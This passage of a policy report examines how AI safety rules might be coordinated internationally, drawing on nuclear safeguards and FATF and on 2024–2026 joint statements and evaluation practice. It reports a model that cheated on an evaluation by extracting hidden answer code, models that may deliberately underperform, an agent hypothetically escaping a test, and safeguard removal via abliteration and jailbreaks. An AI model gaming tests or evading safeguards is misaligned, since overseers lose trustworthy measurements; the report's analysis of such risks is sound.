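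The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested this for their book *Global Shell Games* (2014). Posing as consultants, they asked more than 3,700 firms around the world to set up companies for them. Nearly half of the replies contained no request for proper identification. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States, but the system puts most of its pressure on small and poor states.

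The largest economies face less risk of being put on FATF's lists. In 2016 FATF rated the United States non-compliant on company ownership but never grey-listed it. Congress passed a law to fix the problem in 2021, and in 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from reporting under it. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but did not blacklist it, despite repeated requests from Ukraine. Nearly every government still accepts the minimum standard on paper, but compliance is much less reliable.

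### Four conditions

The minimums that lasted tended to have one written standard, outside verification of the regional body, a benefit that governments valued, and no exemptions for favoured states. None of the five cases fully meets all four conditions.

| Case | One written standard | Outside verification | Benefit of complying | Exemptions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euratom | Yes | The IAEA takes its own measurements | A place in the NPT and nuclear trade | France and Britain, as nuclear powers | Held |
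| ABACC | Yes for declared material; the Additional Protocol is optional | The IAEA inspects alongside ABACC | A neighbour's trust and access to sensitive exports | A temporary substitute with no deadline | Held for declared material only |
| India and the NSG | Yes, until the group waived it | Civilian plants only | Foreign reactors and fuel | India | Weakened |
| Wassenaar | Yes, but members stopped agreeing on updates | None | Limited | None formally | Fell behind |
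| FATF | Yes | FATF reviews regional reports and controls the lists | Easier access to finance | The largest economies, in practice | Held on paper, uneven in practice |

A written standard matters most when a region asks for different treatment. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's 2010 draft would have treated a regional arrangement as an equal alternative to the Additional Protocol, but the 2011 text kept the Protocol as the goal. That small change let the suppliers accommodate Brazil without lowering the standard for the next applicant. A deadline for reaching the goal would have made the text better. The Wassenaar Arrangement shows that somebody must also be able to revise the standard when one member objects.

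Outside verification works only if the verifier can report that it doesn't know. In 1981 the IAEA's director general told his board that the agency could no longer verify the fuel at one reactor in India and one in Pakistan. He accused neither country of breaking its agreement, but his report put enough pressure on both governments that they accepted additional measures. If Euratom had won the argument in the 1970s and supplied the IAEA with ready-made conclusions, the IAEA could not have made such a statement about Europe.

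The benefit of complying has to be something that others can withhold. FATF's lists have force because banks act on them, whereas Wassenaar's members had little left to withhold from Russia after 2022 because of the sanctions already in place. Benefits can also encourage the wrong behaviour. If passing laws is enough to get a country off a list, it will pass them even if they achieve little, so assessors have to measure results.

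Exemptions from global rules do gradual damage because each one gives the next government that wants an exemption an argument for it. During the NPT negotiations, Japan and the European states without nuclear weapons opposed a rule that would require safeguards only for countries like themselves. Those negotiations led to the agreement under which the United States accepts IAEA safeguards at home, according to the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Agreement between the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency*. The agreement was a useful gesture, but it left in place the division between states with and without nuclear weapons, and Brazil was still citing that division four decades later as a reason not to sign the protocol.

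However, both the NPT and the NSG survived their exemptions, and there would have been no NPT without special status for the existing nuclear powers. Five cases can show that exemptions do damage, but not that a single exemption destroys a regime. The damage depends on who is exempted. India was one buyer among many, whereas an AI minimum that exempted the United States or China would leave out much of what it was meant to control.

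### Where AI differs

Nuclear inspectors have an agreed unit to count. INFCIRC/193 requires Euratom to report plutonium in grams, and it defines an "effective kilogram" that weights uranium by how useful it is for a bomb. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, the formula is:

effective kilograms = weight in kilograms × enrichment²

For example, 25 kg of uranium enriched to 93%, roughly enough for an inexperienced builder's first bomb, counts as 25 × 0.93² ≈ 21.6 effective kilograms. The same weight of ordinary reactor fuel, enriched to 4%, counts as 25 × 0.04² = 0.04. The highly enriched uranium counts 540 times as much, so inspectors can concentrate on it.

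In the 1970s the IAEA was planning its inspections around the loss of 8 kg of plutonium, and it still uses that figure because the physics of a bomb has not changed. AI has no comparable unit, because a compute threshold goes out of date within a few years and governments have not agreed on a capability threshold to use instead.

Weights also defeat the basic method of nuclear accounting. Inspectors compare what the records say a plant should hold with what they find there:

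material unaccounted for = book inventory − physical inventory

Stealing 8 kg of plutonium adds 8 kg to the amount missing from an inventory, but copying a model's weights adds nothing because the original file is still in place. Chips are more like plutonium in this respect, because a stolen chip is missing from its rack.

The nuclear system has always been weakest where it had to control something that could be copied. In the 1970s France cancelled the sale of a reprocessing plant to Pakistan, but only after Pakistan had the blueprints. The IAEA's agreement covering Germany's technology sales to Brazil tried to deal with copying by requiring Brazil to report any other plant it built within 20 years using essentially the same process, and to accept safeguards there. Fischer calls the idea far-fetched and notes that it depended on the buyer's good faith. Brazilian engineers reportedly used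 what they learned from the German process in a separate, uninspected programme. But they still had to find uranium and build the machines, which took years, whereas someone who copies a model's weights already has the finished product.

The speed of change in AI is an equally serious problem. Euratom and the IAEA took six years after signing to settle their working arrangements, and the NSG took seven years to revise one part of its guidelines. FATF's last full round of assessments lasted about a decade. But open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months. An AI agreement negotiated as slowly as any of these precedents would take effect several model generations too late, unless it let a technical body update the tests without a new negotiation.

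Private ownership distinguishes AI from nuclear power less than it first appears, because many of the European nuclear plants under safeguards also belonged to companies. The IAEA promised to protect those companies' commercial secrets, and Euratom could insist that IAEA staff examine especially sensitive designs on Euratom's premises. AI developers could ask for similar terms. But companies lead AI development to a degree that nuclear firms never led nuclear technology, and much of what inspectors would want to see is what AI companies most want to hide from competitors.

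Profit also makes governments less willing to share control. In the 1970s the IAEA studied whether several countries could jointly own enrichment and reprocessing plants, so that each would watch the others. No one took up the idea. Pierre Huet, who had launched three joint European nuclear ventures, thought governments cooperated while a technology was far from the market and chose national projects once they expected to profit soon. Frontier AI is already a large business, which is a problem for proposals to develop it in a single international laboratory.

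Nuclear and AI rules both have a gap for military use. The NPT lets a state withdraw material from safeguards to fuel submarines, and Fischer records that officials recognised this early as a serious loophole. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. The gap is wider for AI because a defence ministry and a commercial customer can use the same model weights at the same time, whereas uranium in a submarine's reactor can't also fuel a power station.

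FATF is in some ways a better comparison than the IAEA. It deals with private companies, money that crosses borders in seconds, and conduct that inspectors can't physically measure as they can nuclear material. It has applied one standard through nine regional bodies without a treaty. But FATF can tolerate many failures, because a bank that launders money does limited harm and the authorities can punish it afterwards. A model that helps someone start an epidemic may do irreversible damage the first time a country's compliance turns out to be superficial.

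## What have governments in different blocs already agreed?

Governments issued a series of joint statements on advanced AI between September and November 2026, none of them legally binding. The main AI treaty open to countries in several regions dates from 2024 and mostly concerns human rights. These texts cover nearly all the dangers that a global minimum standard would address, but they create very few duties.

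### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The EU, Britain and the United States, then under President Biden, signed at once, and Canada and Japan followed in 2025. States that sign don't have to carry out the treaty until they also ratify it. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from Council of Europe members.

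A state that joins the convention must ensure that public authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For other companies, the state can apply these duties or take different measures with the same aim. It must also have rules for assessing and reducing risks, including tests before first use where appropriate, and must consider whether to ban some uses.

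The convention excludes much of what matters for dangerous capabilities. A government need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, although these must still comply with international law. The convention does not cover national defence at all. A government could therefore treat a model that finds flaws in foreign networks as a security matter and have no obligations to the other parties under the convention.

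The convention also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That exception might cover an agent that escaped from a test and broke into a hospital's records, but it would be harder to apply to a model that learned to design pathogens and never left the laboratory.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

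At the UN General Assembly's annual gathering in September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues. President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a joint appeal there, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The 22 people who signed it on 21 September represented 20 states and the European Commission.

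They want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols that include mandatory tests before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore an institution that would set standards, enable verification, and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

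The signatories make no specific promises. They direct their demand for mandatory testing at companies, but only a government can make a test mandatory, and none of them promised to pass such a law. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* points out that they also did not ask for a slowdown.

In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp of the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch argues that a worldwide agreement is the wrong priority because it would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He says the EU and the United States could act now by enforcing European law and existing laws against hacking, and by making developers liable. These measures would work better against OpenAI or Anthropic than against a Chinese developer that sells nothing in either market.

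### The Paris Declaration

French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November, many of them by video. Governments and companies signed the resulting *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), the most detailed of the autumn's texts. Its wording ranges in strength from "commit" to "recognize" to "acknowledge".

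Developers made some of the firmest promises. They commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build mechanisms that can shut down the operations they control, including during training and internal use. The shutdown commitment covers unreleased models more clearly than the EU's AI Act or China's generative AI rules do. The promise on outside testing is weaker, because developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which lets each company decide that a test isn't appropriate.

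The developers acknowledge the danger that users will remove safeguards from open-weight models, but they accept no limit on what they may publish. One way to remove safeguards is "abliteration", which edits a model's weights so that it stops refusing requests.

Governments commit to give whistleblowers secure channels for raising concerns about systemic risks. They also recognise that laws should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders, but they commit to nothing further on liability, so a bank in Barbados that lost money to a foreign company's AI agent would have no new claim.

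All the signatories agree to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models, focused particularly on cyberattack, CBRN weapons and loss of control. They also agree to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository. If the repository is created, this could help countries that can't test frontier models themselves. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's announcement set no timetable or sanctions.

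The weakest point is the promise to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise. A company whose government has no standards can keep this promise without doing anything. The wording probably helped attract countries with different systems. Libnanews reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. But the wording also means that the declaration sets no minimum standard of its own, and Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak.

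### The United Nations talks

The UN General Assembly decided in 2025 to hold a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments could compare experience and discuss cooperation, but gave it no power to make rules. At the first session, in Geneva in July 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres appealed for worldwide controls on AI, according to Johnson's *From AI to 'killer robots'*. He warned in his opening remarks, *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, that companies were deploying the technology faster than anyone could keep up.

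The Dialogue's main achievement so far is broad attendance. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI, according to UN News. This gives the UN a better claim than the Paris group to speak for countries that import AI, but presumably very few of those 111 have a frontier developer to regulate.

Guterres was more specific on 23 November, at the summit that the UN and Barbados held in Bridgetown. He asked member states to draw up, within the next year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks with independent and credible oversight, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. The framework is meant to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models, according to UN News. WAM reports that Guterres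 also wants comparable assessments and common terminology, but does not want every country to follow the same model.

The framework sounds close to a global minimum standard, but it would have no legal force. Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reports that Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, described it as a structure on which countries could build their own safety institutions, not a treaty or a regulation. It is unclear how anyone could independently oversee a voluntary framework.

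The summit also produced the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) describes it mainly as an appeal to governments, companies and foundations to invest in AI capacity in poorer countries. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence that the United States or China had committed to anything at the summit. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to meet the one-year target or abandon it.

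### The American and Chinese incident channel

Trump and Xi made their most concrete AI agreement in Washington in September. According to the White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two governments set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents. The Chinese foreign ministry's account is similar, but it refers to AI where the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence".

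Neither account defines an incident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, an investor interviewed by AFP asked whether the term covers a stolen model, an intrusion by an AI system or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

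The channel could still be useful. Suppose an American developer's AI agent breaks into the network of a Chinese port during a test. Chinese officials might mistake this for a deliberate attack, and a quick call from Washington could prevent retaliation. But the published terms don't require either government to call, to call within a set time, or to provide evidence. Chinese officials would have to decide whether to believe the explanation.

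When Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for better coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough, and the United States had not yet published its account.

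The principle that humans should stay involved in military decisions extends a November 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which Pravda's *O jadrových zbraniach by nemala rozhodovať umelá inteligencia* reported at the time. Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin signed a joint declaration in Shenzhen. *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația* (2026) lists its subjects as strategic stability, international security and energy, and does not mention AI.

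### The G20

The G20 includes the United States, China, India, Britain, the EU and Saudi Arabia, so a safety rule that all its members accepted would cover nearly every frontier developer. Under the American presidency of 2026, the group has focused on other subjects. Its innovation ministers met in North Carolina and agreed a statement on 2 September. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) lists six subjects, including pro-innovation policy, technical training, intellectual property and supply chains, but not severe risks from AI.

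G20 leaders are due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December. A White House official said Washington would press members not to create new bodies to oversee AI, according to Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*. NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* lists the summit's three main themes as AI innovation, deregulation and energy. The final text is not yet settled, and Осколкова (2026), in *США хотят узаконить тарифные войны Трампа на саммите G20*, reports a dispute over trade and a last round of drafting on 11 and 12 December.

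Britain takes over the presidency in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to put AI at the front of its agenda, according to Libnanews. He would still need American consent, because the group works by consensus.

### Who signed what

The Call and the Paris Declaration both gained signatories after their launch. Stanciuc (*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026) counted 21 countries and the Commission behind the Call on 22 September, one more country than the day before. Gill put the total at 32 states and the Commission by 20 November.

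The first lists of Paris signatories conflict. The Canadian prime minister's office named six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society groups, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026). The Dutch government's list adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but has only nine companies. Its nine countries are France and the eight whose leaders attended, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), so the Dutch government may have listed attendees rather than signatories. Gill counted 17 states and ten developers by 20 November, and Macron claimed 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders on 23 November, but neither named them.

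For texts that stayed open for signature, the table shows support at launch. The table includes the February 2025 Paris AI summit statement, which had 61 original signatories and supported open, inclusive and ethical AI, according to RTP's *Mais de 60 países sem EUA e Reino Unido pedem IA ética*.

| Text | United States | China | EU | UK | India | Gulf states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention, September 2024 | Signed | No | Signed | Signed | No | None |
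| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | No | Signed | Signed | No | Signed | UAE |
| G20 innovation ministers' statement, 2 September 2026 | Agreed | Agreed | Agreed | Agreed | Agreed | Saudi Arabia |
| Call for Control, 21 September 2026 | No | No | Commission president signed | No | No | Bahrain and UAE |
| Incident channel and dialogue, September 2026 | Agreed | Agreed | Not a party | Not a party | Not a party | Not parties |
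| Paris Declaration, 9 November 2026 | No | No | No, but three members signed | Lists conflict | No | Bahrain |

The Bridgetown statement is not included because its hosts issued it themselves. The EU is absent from the Paris Declaration, which is odd because it is the only bloc with a binding law on frontier models. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reports that no official EU representative took part in the meeting.

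The companies' signatures may matter more than those of some governments. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed in Paris, so several leading developers accepted terms that the American government did not. Google and Meta did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, and none of the original ten companies is Chinese.

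### Shared subjects and shared duties

Agreement is widest on incidents and human control. The leaders behind the Call, the Paris signatories, Guterres, Trump and Xi all want governments to exchange information when something goes wrong, and several of them also insist that AI stay under human control. The Paris Declaration mentions cyberattacks, and the Call refers to AI systems that exploited vulnerabilities and got into real-world systems. Mass-casualty weapons get less attention. The Paris signatories named them, as ministers had at Seoul in 2024, but the Call does not mention them, and the American and Chinese terms refer only to risks in general.

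Governments that agree on a subject can still disagree about what to do. Everyone supports incident reporting, but the Paris signatories only "recognize the value" of aligning how they classify incidents. Until they align their classifications, a French official and a Canadian one could receive the same report and disagree on whether it describes an incident.

| Text | Capability threshold | Deadline | Verification | Penalty |
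|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | None | First report within two years of joining | Independent oversight at home and reports to the other parties | None in the treaty itself |
| Call for Control | Mentioned but not set | None | Proposed as a task for a future institution | None |
| Incident channel and dialogue | None published | Next exchange by November 2026 | None published | None published |
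| Paris Declaration | None | None | Independent evaluation where appropriate | None |
| Guterres' Bridgetown request | None announced | Framework within a year | Independent oversight proposed | None announced |

The deadlines all concern meetings, reports or drafting, and none requires a developer to test a model or fix a fault. The convention comes closest to verification because its parties must report on how they carry it out, but those reports cover human rights and democracy and leave out national security.

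### Convergence or polite refusal

An optimist would conclude that the major powers are moving toward agreement on the gravest risks while competing over everything else. Neither Washington nor Beijing would gain from terrorists obtaining a pathogen or from a model that nobody can shut down. In November, Xi and Trump promised to work together on AI even though the American rule on remote access to chips took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting and China's ministries objected to it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said beforehand that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

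The Cold War offers some support for this view. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months later. But each country could detect many of the other's tests from abroad with seismometers and air samples. American officials have no comparable way to learn whether a Chinese developer tested its model for dangerous capabilities.

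Sceptics can point out that the United States and China, the states with the most frontier developers, have accepted only bilateral or voluntary terms on dangerous capabilities. The United States backed the San Francisco Declaration against technology theft and the White House Accord with its own companies, but neither sets a capability threshold. The US signature on the Council of Europe's convention is formally an exception, but a small one because of the convention's exclusions for security and defence. China signed the 2025 statement on ethical AI, which was too general to restrict anyone.

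In CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, Trump also said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open its AI up to China, because a country in the lead has no reason to. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that Trump's confidence in the US lead gives him more room to allow safety talks, but that an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. If Chan is right about why Trump can allow the talks, they could become harder as China catches up.

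The sceptics have the stronger argument about obligations. Convergence remains possible, but the evidence for it so far is mostly statements that require little of the two governments. The September terms do not include a shared definition of an incident with a time limit for reporting one. Such a definition would be much stronger evidence, and it would not require either side to slow down or reveal a model's weights.

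## Can one region rely on another's tests and inspections?

A regulator that wants to know whether a foreign model is dangerous can run its own tests or accept the results of testers abroad. Accepting foreign results would spare developers repeating the same test in every region and would help countries that have no testers of their own. But scores for advanced models depend heavily on how the testers work, and testers in different countries have only begun to agree on methods. Tests also miss any model that a developer hides, so regions need ways to find undeclared training runs.

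### What a foreign result has to include

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a group of government testing bodies, published its first joint guidance, *Best Practice* (2026), in July. It advises evaluators to record most of what a foreign regulator would need to know about a test's set-up. A regulator that wants to rely on the result needs five things:

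- The same model. A product name is not enough, because NAAIMES warns that different hosting companies may serve one underlying model with materially different capabilities.
- The test conditions. These include the tools the model could use, the number of attempts and the amount of computing it could spend on each task.
- The testers' access. A model with its safeguards on may refuse a task that it could do, so the regulator has to know whether the developer switched them off.
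- A shared threshold. Two regulators can agree on a score and still disagree on whether it means "significant" help with a weapon.
- Protection of secrets. The regulator needs enough evidence to check the result, but if the test questions leak, developers can train their models on them.

### Two scores on one day

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model must work out without instructions. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, the ARC Prize foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested it with two harnesses. A harness is the software that gives a model tools, memory and a way to act. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other, the "Provider Adapter", preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long sessions. The table gives some results from the foundation's report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

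| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. The change of software also makes false comparisons easy. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the lower score came from the standard harness.

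Both of Astra's scores are valid. The standard harness is better for ranking models from different companies, while the adapter gives a better idea of what Astra can do with good software. A regulator worried about misuse should care more about the adapter score, because a serious attacker would use the best software available.

Cyber tests, which do measure a dangerous capability, have the same problem as ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites an AISI test in which raising a model's token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved its performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the largest budget, so the test gave only a lower bound on what the model could do.

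### When the model cheats

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depended on how METR counted the attempts in which the model cheated.

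| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, relying on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

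### A capability threshold in law

Suppose a law requires extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, about one working week. GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt if cheating counted as failure, but covered under either of the other methods. Unless the law specified how to count cheating, two regulators could apply it to the same test data and disagree. The best method depends on the danger the law addresses. A model that cheats on a research task has not done the research, whereas one that breaks into the test's hidden files has shown some hacking skill.

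Chance causes disagreement too. Suppose that a law restricts any model that completes a simulated attack in at least half of its attempts, and that a certain model's true success rate is 40%. In ten attempts, the number AISI gave Mythos Preview, the chance of five or more successes is about 36.7%. If two institutes each ran the test, the chance that they would reach opposite conclusions is:

2 × 0.367 × 0.633 ≈ 46%

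With 100 attempts each, this falls to about 5%. AISI reported a cost of $85 a run for Anthropic's closed models, so 100 attempts would cost each institute about $8,500, a cheap way to fix the problem of small samples.

The harness is a harder problem. If a law names one, it will soon be out of date and developers can tune their models to it, but otherwise each institute will choose its own. A legislature could instead require testers to find the strongest performance that a capable attacker could get for a stated budget, and let a technical body update the method. METR's use of other evidence suggests that crossing the threshold would then work best as a trigger for closer examination.

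A regulator can also reasonably act on a foreign finding of danger but double-check a foreign finding of safety. If foreign testers show that a model can break into a hardened network, and record how, others can repeat the attack. If they report that it can't, they may have used a poor harness or too small a budget, or the model may have deliberately underperformed.

### The international network

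NAAIMES began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its ten members in July 2026 were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States, as listed in AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

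The members have held three joint testing exercises. The first was a small pilot in 2024 on Meta's Llama 3.1. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Testers put more than 6,000 prompts to two open-weight models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The models' safeguards were stronger in some languages than in others. The reliability of AI graders compared with human reviewers also varied, so some of the apparent differences could come from the grading.

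The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents for fraud, cyberattack and leaks of sensitive information (Australian Department of Industry, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyber tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). The participants focused on how to test agents rather than on how capable the models were. None of the exercises covered biological weapons or loss of control.

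The joint guidance has a similar gap. It covers automated tests that a computer can grade, but leaves out tests of agents, attempts to defeat safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps a human. The strongest evidence about cyberattack capabilities comes from tests of agents, and a regulator would want studies with human participants to judge how much a model helps someone work with a pathogen. The guidance also leaves out how to interpret results, the step at which a threshold would apply. AISI reports that the members will now give particular attention to agents. If that work succeeds, the resulting methods could supply the common framework that the Paris Declaration promised.

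China is not a formal member of the network, though DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* notes that individual Chinese experts joined some of its first meetings, in San Francisco. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment found that the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to the foreign institutes, mainly represented China abroad and did not appear set up to test frontier models itself.

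China has since begun to develop its own tests. Its national cyber emergency team announced an AI security testing initiative in May 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team announced initiative on AI cybersecurity*, 2026). Two months later, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported that the authorities were building a benchmark to address concerns such as data leaks and false answers. If China and the network settle their methods separately, their results will be harder to compare.

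Even governments willing to rely on each other's tests might not know which agency to contact. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that no single American institution is clearly responsible for model evaluation and that Beijing lacks a clearly empowered evaluator of frontier risks. CAISI, the American member of the network, also has duties besides evaluation. In February 2026, its parent agency, NIST (2026), wrote that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions. Other members probably advocate for their own countries' interests less openly, but a Chinese regulator would notice NIST's statement.

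### Testing without permission

Open weights allow an institute to test a foreign model without asking its developer or government. AISI did this with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. In September 2025 CAISI reported that one of the three DeepSeek models it had tested complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards. The American models tested for comparison complied with 8%. A Chinese institute that doubted these results could download the same weights and try to reproduce them.

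American and British testers can examine the leading Chinese models, but Chinese testers have less access to the leading American ones, which are closed and which OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell access to in China. China would have to trust American results, while anyone could inspect its own models. Governments also use test results for commercial ends. The American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the DeepSeek findings as a reason not to rely on foreign AI. He may have been right about the safeguards, but the Chinese government could easily dismiss the tests as marketing.

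### Recognising results or certifying states

Mutual recognition would turn informal trust between testers into a legal duty to accept each other's results. It is one route to regulatory interoperability, which *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) defines as intentional overlap and consistency between different countries' rules. In the narrow form of mutual recognition, testers in one country check a product against another country's rules. In the broader form, each country accepts the other's rules as good enough.

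The European Union and the United States agreed in 1998 to work towards accepting each other's inspections of drug factories. They fully achieved this for human medicines only in 2019, after the American regulator had assessed the inspectorate of every EU member state. In aviation, European authorities relied heavily on American approval of the Boeing 737 MAX. After two crashes killed 346 people, the European authorities reviewed the aircraft themselves and cleared it two months later than the Americans. Recognition thus requires much checking in advance, and regulators must be able to withdraw it.

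Regulators do not yet have much to recognise from other regions when it comes to frontier AI. California does not certify models as safe, so the EU has no Californian certificate to accept. China's regulator approves services before launch, but mainly checks their content. In *Position*, Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) propose a machine-readable label that would accompany a model across borders, but it would mainly cover bias, energy use and the origin of training data. Regulators could soon recognise a test report at most, and only if both sides agreed on its contents.

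*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes certifying whole jurisdictions instead. An international organisation would set minimum standards and check whether each state's regulation met them, leaving the state to supervise its own companies. Certified states would ban imports of goods from uncertified states that contain AI or were made with it. They could also refuse to export chips and other AI inputs to those states.

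Certification needs fewer agreements than mutual recognition. If n jurisdictions recognise each other in pairs, they need n(n − 1) ÷ 2 agreements, which is 10 for five jurisdictions and 190 for 20. Under certification, each state needs only one assessment. Certification also reveals less, because the international body examines the regulator and does not have to enter every laboratory. The trade penalty gives states a reason to join, which voluntary mutual recognition does not.

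But the import ban is difficult to apply. Customs officers can't see whether a Chinese engineer used an uncertified model to design a washing machine, and the ban would also miss model weights downloaded for free. The largest economies could probably resist it, as they have resisted the Financial Action Task Force's lists. A ban between the United States and China would be so costly that neither would believe the other's threat to impose one. The scheme also covers only civilian AI. It seems more useful for keeping smaller states from becoming havens than for disciplining the two countries where most frontier developers are.

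Both approaches still need good tests. A certifying body would have to judge whether a state's regulator could detect a dangerous model, and it would have the same trouble with harnesses and cheating.

### Finding undeclared training

A developer could pass every test by showing inspectors one model and hiding another. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide preventing this into three tasks: supervising chips in declared data centres, making sure that new chips go only to those centres, and finding chips that are already hidden. They think the first two are technically feasible today, because inspectors can shut down a declared site as a last resort and only a handful of companies make the necessary parts. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as training gets cheaper. Their analysis leaves out legal and political obstacles.

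In a comparison of eight treaty proposals, seven included a register of chip locations. Current knowledge falls far short of that. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings that house only 15%. Epoch looked only for large sites, and a government with sales records and informants would find more.

Satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips. At 16 bits and 40% efficiency, those chips would deliver:

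10,000 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second

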